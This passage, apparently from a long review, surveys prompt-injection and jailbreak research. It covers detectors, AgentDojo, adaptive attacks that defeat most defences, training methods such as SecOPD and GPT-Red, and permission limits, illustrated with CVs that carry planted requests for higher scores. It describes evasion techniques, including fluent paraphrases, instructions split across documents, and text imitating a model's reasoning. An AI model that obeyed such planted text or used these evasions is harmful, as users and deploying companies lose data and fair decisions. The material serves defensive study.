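These assumptions suit the gibberish attacks that the defences were designed to stop. A fluent jailbreak depends on the meaning of the whole message, so a good paraphrase preserves the attack. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it cut 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the prompt. No prompt exceeded the perplexity threshold at any of five settings. The zero detections in 3,000 records are less impressive than they sound, because the records reuse the same 100 prompts and the filter's designers had already said that it fails on attacks written by people.

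Automated attacks can also use fluent text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a method that produces gibberish with one in which a language model writes and revises readable text. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the readable attacks succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time and the gibberish attacks 24.1 per cent. A perplexity filter therefore mainly catches the less effective attacks.

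Pratap and colleagues also report that the defences raised the attack success rate in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, but this finding is weaker. A perplexity filter can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so it can't make a model easier to jailbreak. Yet the success rate of attacks on Gemma rose from 0 to 5 per cent with the filter in place, which must be due to chance or errors in the automated scoring. The largest rise, from 24 to 38 per cent for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03, and 30 comparisons would produce roughly one such result by chance.

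The sixth defence was a monitor for conversations in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over four polite messages. The monitor scores each message and keeps a running total:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

The score ℓᵢ is positive if message i looks more like an attack than like ordinary conversation, and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If the four messages score 0.5, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, G takes the values 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.7, all well below a threshold of 3.

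Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 such conversations, and 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, or 12 per cent. It also raised an alarm in 15 per cent of the other 3,474. Pratap and colleagues call these conversations clean, but they appear to be failed attacks, in which an alarm is not a mistake. The 15 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often the monitor would raise false alarms for ordinary users. The 12 per cent detection rate is poor, but it combines two methods of scoring. Half the conversations were scored with a keyword list and half by a language model, so the pooled result doesn't show how well the language model did.

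### What classifiers learn from past attacks

A classifier trained on examples may learn what past attacks looked like without learning what made them attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors for this problem on about 4,000 safe prompts, 113 safe prompts containing words common in attacks, and the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

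| Detector | Safe prompts flagged | Safe prompts with attack words flagged | Same prompts flagged without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Protect AI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

All five detectors flagged fewer prompts after the words were removed, which supports the finding that detectors respond to surface features. The size of the effect is less clear. Li and colleagues attribute increases of 40 to 50 percentage points to a single inserted word, but removing the words lowered the flagging rates by only 1 to 30 points. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts, so something else about them must have triggered it.

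Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models that developers had retrained to resist injection. They gave two ordinary exam questions in one prompt to a version of Llama 3 retrained with the StruQ method. It refused the first question 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The original model refused the first 0.5 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent. Planted instructions tend to come late in the training examples, and the retrained model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes late.

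### AgentDojo

Most studies of prompt injection in agents now use the same test environment, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office with email and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent has 74 tools across the four, and there are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives

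40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases. In each case the attacker's text sits somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write, such as an incoming email. The agent then works through the user's task with real tool calls, and ordinary code checks afterwards whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

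AgentDojo reports the attack success rate across its security cases, and utility with and without an attack. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and adding a detector lowered that to 8 per cent.

Those attacks were fixed texts written in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Many developers nevertheless tested their defences only against the attack that came with AgentDojo.

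### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. They ran this loop in four ways. One used the target model's gradients, and another trained an attacking model on its own successes and failures. In a third, a language model rewrote the best attempts so far, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

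Eight of the defences were not filters:

| Defence | How it works | Result after the attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% success |
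| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% success |

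The rates come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which defence is strongest. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked, and the rate was 76 per cent for an attacker who didn't.

The other four were detectors. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo cases and also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete:

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, tasks completed |
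|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the number of tasks Gemini completed by almost half. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion, but it also stopped almost no attacks. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so a vendor could pair any of these products with that model and truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

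Many of the texts that got through looked like routine administrative notes and made no obvious attempt to override the user. The email in the EchoLeak attack passed Microsoft's classifier for a similar reason. A detector strict enough to catch such notes would also flag many genuine ones.

The figures above 90 per cent count scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 tries worked, and the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each try. An applicant with one CV and no feedback is much less likely to succeed. In one contest scenario, about 1 per cent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, with or without PromptGuard. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. A filter can't make an attack easier, so that difference probably reflects who took part and what they had learned. With repeated attempts, though, the participants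 between them broke all 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with the automated search, which broke 69 per cent.

### Newer tests and a newer detector

Detectors do better against a weaker attacker. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded and has six rounds to revise its attack. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, it succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time. PIGuard reduced that to 28.0 per cent, and Protect AI reduced it to 15.4. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less often, 0.0 per cent of the time against PIGuard and 7.2 against Protect AI. Each detector also stopped the agent from completing between a quarter and a half of its ordinary tasks.

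PIGuard also missed more attacks when the user's request was vague. It let through 17.3 per cent of attacks when the user had spelled out what to do, but 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the items on a to-do list. In the second case, the attacker's text can be one more item on the list.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) find the same ambiguity in text that Siu and colleagues found in actions. In Chang and colleagues' example, a document contains a sentence asking the reader to send a report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should only summarise that sentence, but if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. A detector that sees only the document must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in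 one of them. Chang and colleagues add that an attacker can split an instruction between two documents, each harmless alone, which defeats a detector that checks them one at a time. They also compared nine sets of prompt-injection tests and found that most cover only a small part of the range of possible attacks.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe a detector called CAD that does use the context. It works one sentence at a time. An embedding model, φ, gives a whole piece of text a single embedding. For a sentence s in a document d that the agent read for a request q, CAD computes

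φ(s) and φ(q, d) − φ(q, d without s)

The first part represents the sentence by itself. The second shows how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. A sentence that fits the task should change that meaning differently from one that doesn't. A small classifier takes both parts as input, and the program deletes any sentence that scores above the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested CAD with AutoDojo's attacker on GPT-4o-mini:

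| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| Protect AI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

On a harder set of tasks, CAD cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 35.1 to 8.6 per cent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent. Training CAD on paraphrased attacks lowered the attack success rate further, to zero on AgentDojo, with a modest drop in completed tasks. CAD added almost nothing to the running time.

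This is the best result for a detector against an attacker who adapts, but the attacker was the weaker kind. The study did not test CAD against contest participants or an attacker with 800 tries per scenario, and the attacker it used came from the same research group as the detector. Liu and colleagues also generated the training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four settings, although the harder tasks include tools and goals that CAD had not seen.

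CAD would probably do poorly on the CV scorer's hardest case, a planted request for a higher score, because such a sentence fits fairly well with a request to score a CV.

### A million documents a day

Most of these studies give attacks and harmless text similar weight, but attacks are rare in most companies' documents. Suppose a company's agents read one million documents a day, ten of which contain planted instructions, and a detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten and flags about 5,000 harmless documents, so only about one alert in 500 is real.

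The general formula is

P(malicious | alert) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of documents that are malicious. Improving d hardly helps, since a perfect detection rate would still leave ten real alerts among about 5,010. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, which is 500 times lower. If a member of staff needs one minute per alert, 5,000 alerts take 83 hours of work a day, and people who find nothing in hundreds of alerts in a row tend to stop looking closely.

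A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent is also optimistic. The lowest rate that Li and colleagues measured on their main set of safe prompts was 7.4 per cent, which would mean 74,000 false alarms a day. Their prompts aren't a sample of any company's documents, so the rate in use could be much lower or higher. A company can measure its own rate before buying the detector by running it on last month's documents.

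The same detector could work well for the CV scorer. If ten of the 400 applicants plant instructions, it catches about ten CVs and wrongly flags about two, so roughly five in six alerts are real, and a recruiter can read all twelve CVs. Most alerts are real because malicious documents are much more common among applications for a job that attracts cheats than in a company's general email. This still depends on the 99 per cent detection rate, which would fall if applicants learned which detector the company uses and practised on a copy.

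### Vendors' claims and what detectors are good for

Cisco claims that its semantic inspection can keep up with attackers who change their methods. Nasr and colleagues tested that ability in four other detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and all four did badly. None of these studies tested Cisco's product, which examines agents' actions as well as text, so the results don't prove the claim false. But a buyer has good reason to doubt it until Cisco publishes error rates, which its post omits, measured against attackers who have had time to adapt.

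Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard and CAD stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks, which is useful because many real attackers will copy a text that worked elsewhere. Detectors also make attackers work harder. In the cases that the automated search broke, the median number of tries before the first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 to 46 with PIGuard. The extra tries give a company more chances to notice that one sender's messages keep setting off the detector, but they help little if its staff have 5,000 other alerts to read.

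A detector's benefit also depends on the model it protects. Hofer and colleagues' automated attacks succeeded about 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5, and Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3 per cent of cases without any defence. Liu and colleagues expect many companies to keep using cheaper models that are easier to mislead, and a light detector probably helps those models most.

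Detectors may also be needed to judge the content of messages when rules about their sources don't help. Chang and colleagues point to messages from a dishonest coworker or from a source wrongly labelled as trusted. A system that restricts only what outsiders' text can do would let these through.

How a company acts on a detector's output matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If the CV scorer sends flagged CVs to a recruiter, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of the recruiter's time. But if it rejects them automatically, an honest applicant loses the chance of an interview, and neither the applicant nor the company is likely to find out.

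## Training models to follow some sources over others

If a model could read an instruction planted in a CV and carry on with its task, a company would not have to detect or reject the CV. AI companies try to produce this behaviour by training models to respect an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), gives the usual order, from highest to lowest priority, as system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool outputs.

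In the CV scorer, the developer's rule about nationality outranks the recruiter's messages, so the scorer should decline if the recruiter tries to override it. The recruiter's messages outrank the CV, so if a CV contains a sentence asking for a high mark, the scorer should read it as part of the CV and not as an instruction. The same ranking covers direct and indirect injection. It works less well for the hiring policy, which ranks no higher than a CV, so the developer has to add a higher-ranked instruction to follow the policy.

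Ranking sources only helps if the model can tell where each piece of text came from and gives that origin more weight than the wording. To help it do this, developers can label the text or change the model.

### Labels in the prompt

The simplest label is a pair of delimiters around the CV, with a line in the developer's instructions saying that everything between them is data. An applicant can copy the delimiters, but the program can delete any copies from the CV before adding its own. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks outside text more thoroughly. One version puts an unusual character between all the words, so every part of a long CV carries the mark.

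Labels work with any model, including one that a company can use but not train. But the model has not been trained to give the label priority over the text it marks, and spotlighting, a labeling method, did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) applies labelling to CVs and compares it with filtering. The tool drops text that the page wouldn't display, converts disguised characters to ordinary ones and redacts known attack phrases. It then puts the remaining text inside a fence, a pair of markers whose contents the operator's instructions define as data. Barach generated 104 CVs and planted instructions in 72 of them, half in familiar wording and half in paraphrases meant to evade the filters. An attack counted as successful if the screening program followed the planted instruction, scored the CV more than 10 points out of 100 higher than the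 same CV without it, or raised the CV to the best verdict.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting known phrases | 61.1% |
| Dropping undisplayed text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |
| Fence and filters | 0% |

The screener in this test was a short program, not a language model. It obeyed instructions outside the fence and never obeyed any inside it, so the fence was bound to score zero. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect a fence only partially, but thinks the fence would still rank ahead of the filters. That ranking also depends on the program's rule, since a real model that obeyed a third of the instructions inside the fence would do worse than the three filters did. The experiment shows how well a fence would work for a model that fully respected it.

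The detection results don't depend on that rule. *ResumeShield* flagged 68 of the 72 planted instructions and none of the 32 clean CVs. The four it missed were all paraphrases in visible text. Barach calls this a dilemma for the applicant, because hidden text can be detected by the fact that it is hidden, and visible text can be read by a recruiter. The CV scorer weakens the dilemma by sending invitations automatically, so a recruiter might not open the CV until after the applicant has been invited.

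Barach also cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, around 1 per cent of which contained hidden instructions. The study found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions. Labels do not help against invented qualifications, because the model is supposed to treat a claim about experience as data and give it weight.

### Training on pairs of answers

StruQ, published in 2025, reserved special tokens to separate instructions from data and trained a model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, added examples of wrong answers for the model to avoid. Meta-SecAlign, a later version built with researchers at Meta, puts outside text in its own type of message, separate from the user's.

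Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, set out how Meta-SecAlign's training works. Applied to the CV scorer, an example might look like this. The input is a recruiter's request to summarise an applicant's accounting experience, and, in the separate channel for outside text, a CV into which the trainers have inserted an unrelated request for a list of cheeses. The preferred answer, y⁺, is the summary. The rejected answer, y⁻, is the list of cheeses. The training method, called direct preference optimisation, computes

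Δ = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

loss = −log σ(β·Δ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a particular answer to this input, and π₀ is the same probability from a copy frozen before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly Δ affects the loss. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so Δ is 0, σ gives one half and the loss is 0.69. Each update changes the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. If, after some updates, the model is twice as likely to write the summary and half as likely to write the list, then Δ is log 2 + log 2, about 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss has fallen to 0.22. Peng and colleagues trained on about 19,000 examples.

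Training the open model Qwen3.6-27B this way cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 26.7 to 5.5 per cent without reducing the number of tasks the model completed. Peng and colleagues then ran PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defended one and gives it ten tries per example. PISmith succeeded on 94.0 per cent of examples against the trained model and 97.9 per cent against the undefended one.

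### Scoring each token

Peng and colleagues trace this weakness to answers that do both things, such as giving a good summary and then adding the cheeses. Such an answer is neither y⁺ nor y⁻, and a training method that gives the whole answer one score can't show the model which part was wrong.

Their own method, SecOPD, scores every token. The model in training answers the CV that contains the planted request. The frozen original model then works out how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens had the CV been clean:

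score = log p(token | clean CV, original model) − log p(token | planted request, model in training)

When the model in training moves on to the cheeses, it might give "Cheddar" a probability of 0.5. The original model, with no request for cheese in its input, might give it 0.0005, so the score is about −6.9 and the update makes the token less likely. For "audit" in the summary, the model in training might give a probability of 0.4 and the original model 0.5, so the score is about +0.2.

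| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | PISmith | AgentDojo, fixed attack | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| One score per answer (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

The 9.0 per cent is impressive because the training examples were simple, mostly a plain request added at the start or end of the text. But it comes from tasks in which the planted request asks the model to include certain words in its answer. For tool calls, Peng and colleagues tried only a fixed attack. SecOPD did barely better than Meta-SecAlign against it, and worse than the method with one score per answer, though that method completed fewer tasks.

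SecOPD suits the hardest case for the CV scorer, a planted request for a higher mark. The original model scores the CV without the planted passage, and training pushes the scorer towards that mark, so nobody has to know what mark the CV deserves. This follows from the method, but Peng and colleagues don't report a test of it.

A model trained this way reasons as if the planted request were absent, so its reasoning wouldn't alert a monitor to an attack. The method also needs the program to label outside text correctly. Peng and colleagues say it can't protect an agent that has to work out from context which parts of its input to trust.

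### Training against attacks that change

Attackers use attacks that a model didn't see in training. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions by training it on attacks, but warned that "no model is completely immune". Three projects from 2026 go further by continually changing the attacks during training.

Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on nine kinds of attack in sequence. Models trained this way tend to forget earlier lessons, so COPA keeps old examples and rehearses them. For each one it computes

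margin = log π(safe answer) − log π(unsafe answer)

and rehearses the examples with the lowest margins most often. Attacks succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time against COPA and 22.1 per cent against SecAlign. With rehearsal spread evenly over the old examples, COPA's rate rose to 16.3 per cent. The nine kinds of attack were fixed in advance, though, so this is training on a longer list and doesn't involve an opponent that reacts. Sood and colleagues measured usefulness only with exam questions, which wouldn't reveal a model that had become reluctant to use outside documents.

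In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) use a live opponent. They first rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks, keeping the attacker's goals but making each planted request look like part of the ordinary work and take effect later. The success rate rose from 6.2 to 20.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign, from 14.6 to 33.3 per cent against the detector PIGuard, and from 8.3 to 54.2 per cent against another guard, TSGuard. All three had apparently learned to recognise the style of the older attacks.

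In each round of CODEL's training, a search program looks for attacks that still work on the current model, favouring those that take effect late, and the model then trains on them. At each step of a task, the model earns 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also earns 1.2 for making progress on the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. A model that refuses the attack but abandons the task therefore scores −0.5, while one that refuses and carries on scores 3.2. Across three benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 36.4 to 4.2 per cent. The model completed 83.1 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 60.2 per cent for the best of nine rival defences.

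OpenAI did this on a much larger scale, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for its recent flagship models. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, an internal model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as browsing or programming, and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red tests draft attacks on the defending model and submits one. If automatic checks find that it changed something a real outsider couldn't, it gets no reward. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. GPT-Red tended to settle on one kind of attack when it trained against a single defender, so OpenAI trained it against many.

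GPT-Red discovered attacks in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning, independently of Ye and colleagues. GPT-5.1 resisted these attacks 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

OpenAI's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections and that its general abilities did not suffer. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks in harder tests that OpenAI kept out of training. For one of these tests, OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back some datasets and all agentic programming. Some of the shortfall comes from mislabelled or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

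### How robust frontier models are

The main outside benchmark is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried it out and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

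Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this type, since participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But successes grew in proportion to attempts throughout, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Newer models resist the same attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks transferred from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. GPT-5.6 resisted every competition attack that OpenAI replayed, except for one apparent success that a person judged to be a grading mistake. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, under 4 per cent of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. Against GPT-5.1, it had found a working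 attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human participants.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show that the success of attacks depends heavily on the setting. In figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would have passed 98 per cent after 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have withstood every attempt while others failed quickly.

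Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a success rate on programming tasks of 0.41 per cent for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, against 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic put this under a reassuring headline. Both may be right, since Anthropic's own summary puts Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on programming and computer-use tests, which means it did worse than one of its predecessors.

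A commentary on the next card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports better resistance to indirect injection. It also describes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which is too ready to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This is a gap in the instruction hierarchy, because a model that believes such a claim gives the text containing it a higher rank than it should have.

### Harmless goals and stronger attackers

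Kurakin and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether near-perfect scores mean that the problem is solved. They built 100 synthetic scenarios in which the agent has two unrelated sets of tools and the user's task needs only one. The attacker can write into the last tool result and tries to make the agent call a particular tool from the other set. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's blood pressure and heart rate.

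Most of these goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has lost track of who is giving the instructions. A harmless, unrelated request tests only whether the model follows the right source. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful action.

The attacker is a group of AI agents that try out texts on the model, see the results and share notes. Kurakin and colleagues ran it with four Gemini models of rising ability. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model under attack held out, over 150 tries and then over the full budget of up to 320:

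| Model under attack | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon | 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
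| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon loses no scenarios to the three Flash attackers, but it loses a third of them to an attacker as capable as itself. The three Flash attackers perform about equally well, so most of the effect of attacker ability comes from the jump from Flash to Argon. The last three models in the table, which are open-weight, almost always lose, although they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

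Kurakin and colleagues wanted to test the Gemini model itself, so they switched off the protections, such as classifiers, that Google's customers normally have. In a separate test with those protections on, a version of the attacker running on GLM-5.3 got past Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with only 25 tries at each.

The attacking Gemini models also ran without safety classifiers, which users of the public service can't turn off. A criminal could instead download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. When the attacker ran on those models, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance was about 97 per cent over 150 tries.

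The table may also overstate the models' resistance, because the attackers worked from a fixed collection of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues let Argon start with no strategies and save those that worked from one scenario to the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell from 34 to 5 per cent.

### Why good scores and new attacks can coexist

A transferred attack is a text written for another model or an older one. A score under 1 per cent means that these texts now rarely work, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle new attacks. Gray Swan's organisers also gave each AI company the successful attacks on its own models, to help it make them more robust. If the companies trained on those attacks, part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test. Knowledge benchmarks have a similar problem, but their questions don't adapt to the model as attackers do.

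The competition's rates are also per attempt, while the DeepMind test's are per scenario, so Gemini 4 Argon could resist well over 99 per cent of attempts and still fail in 34 of 100 scenarios.

Models that get better at resisting attacks also get better at writing them. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon abandoned weak approaches sooner than other attackers and was better at making the attacker's request look like a necessary part of the user's task. They suggest that skill at attacking models goes with skill at other kinds of hacking, but the evidence is thin because they compared only five attackers and only Argon clearly stood out. OpenAI expects to benefit from the same trend, since a stronger internal attacker provides better training for the next model. This training helps OpenAI's customers only while the internal attacker is stronger than outside ones. A model already in use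 keeps the training it had at release, while new attackers appear every few months.

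## Limiting what a misled model can do

A company can't know which message will eventually mislead its model, but it can limit in advance how much damage that message will do. It assumes that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and uses ordinary software to restrict what the model can do next. These restrictions apply no matter how an attacker words a message.

### Fewer permissions

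The oldest restriction of this kind is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. According to David C, prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. The company that runs the CV scorer can therefore ask, for each of the scorer's tools, whether it would give an applicant direct access. It would refuse access to the payroll or to an email account that can write to anyone.

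He also recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an exchange on the social network X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, the Agentforce agent could not have opened other customers' records after reading a stranger's form entry, because the stranger had no right to see them.

Applied literally, the rule would break the CV scorer, because an applicant may neither store scores nor send invitations. The company could have the model only return a number. Ordinary code would then store that number in the record of the applicant whose CV it had just passed to the model, so no CV could change another applicant's score. The rule resembles the Biba integrity model, published in 1977, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data may no longer change anything more trustworthy. *Adaptive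 Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses the Biba model to compare recent defences for agents.

Companies that already run agents can start with their existing permission systems. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend checking the user's permissions when the system retrieves data, so that records the user is not allowed to see never reach the context window. They also recommend that a separate program refuse every tool call that no rule permits (default-deny), and that high-impact actions go to a person, however confident the model is.

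Checking the user's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to open the files that leaked. Default-deny rules help more in such cases if they cover where data may go as well as which tools the agent may use.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

Such leaks are possible when an agent can see private data, reads content from people the company doesn't trust, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agents in the EchoLeak and Agentforce cases had all three properties. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of them in any session that doesn't require human approval.

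If a model that scores CVs can also open other applicants' records and send email, a malicious CV could mislead it into emailing their phone numbers to an attacker. The company could make this much harder by withholding the records while the model reads a CV, leaving email to a separate program, or having the recruiter approve each message.

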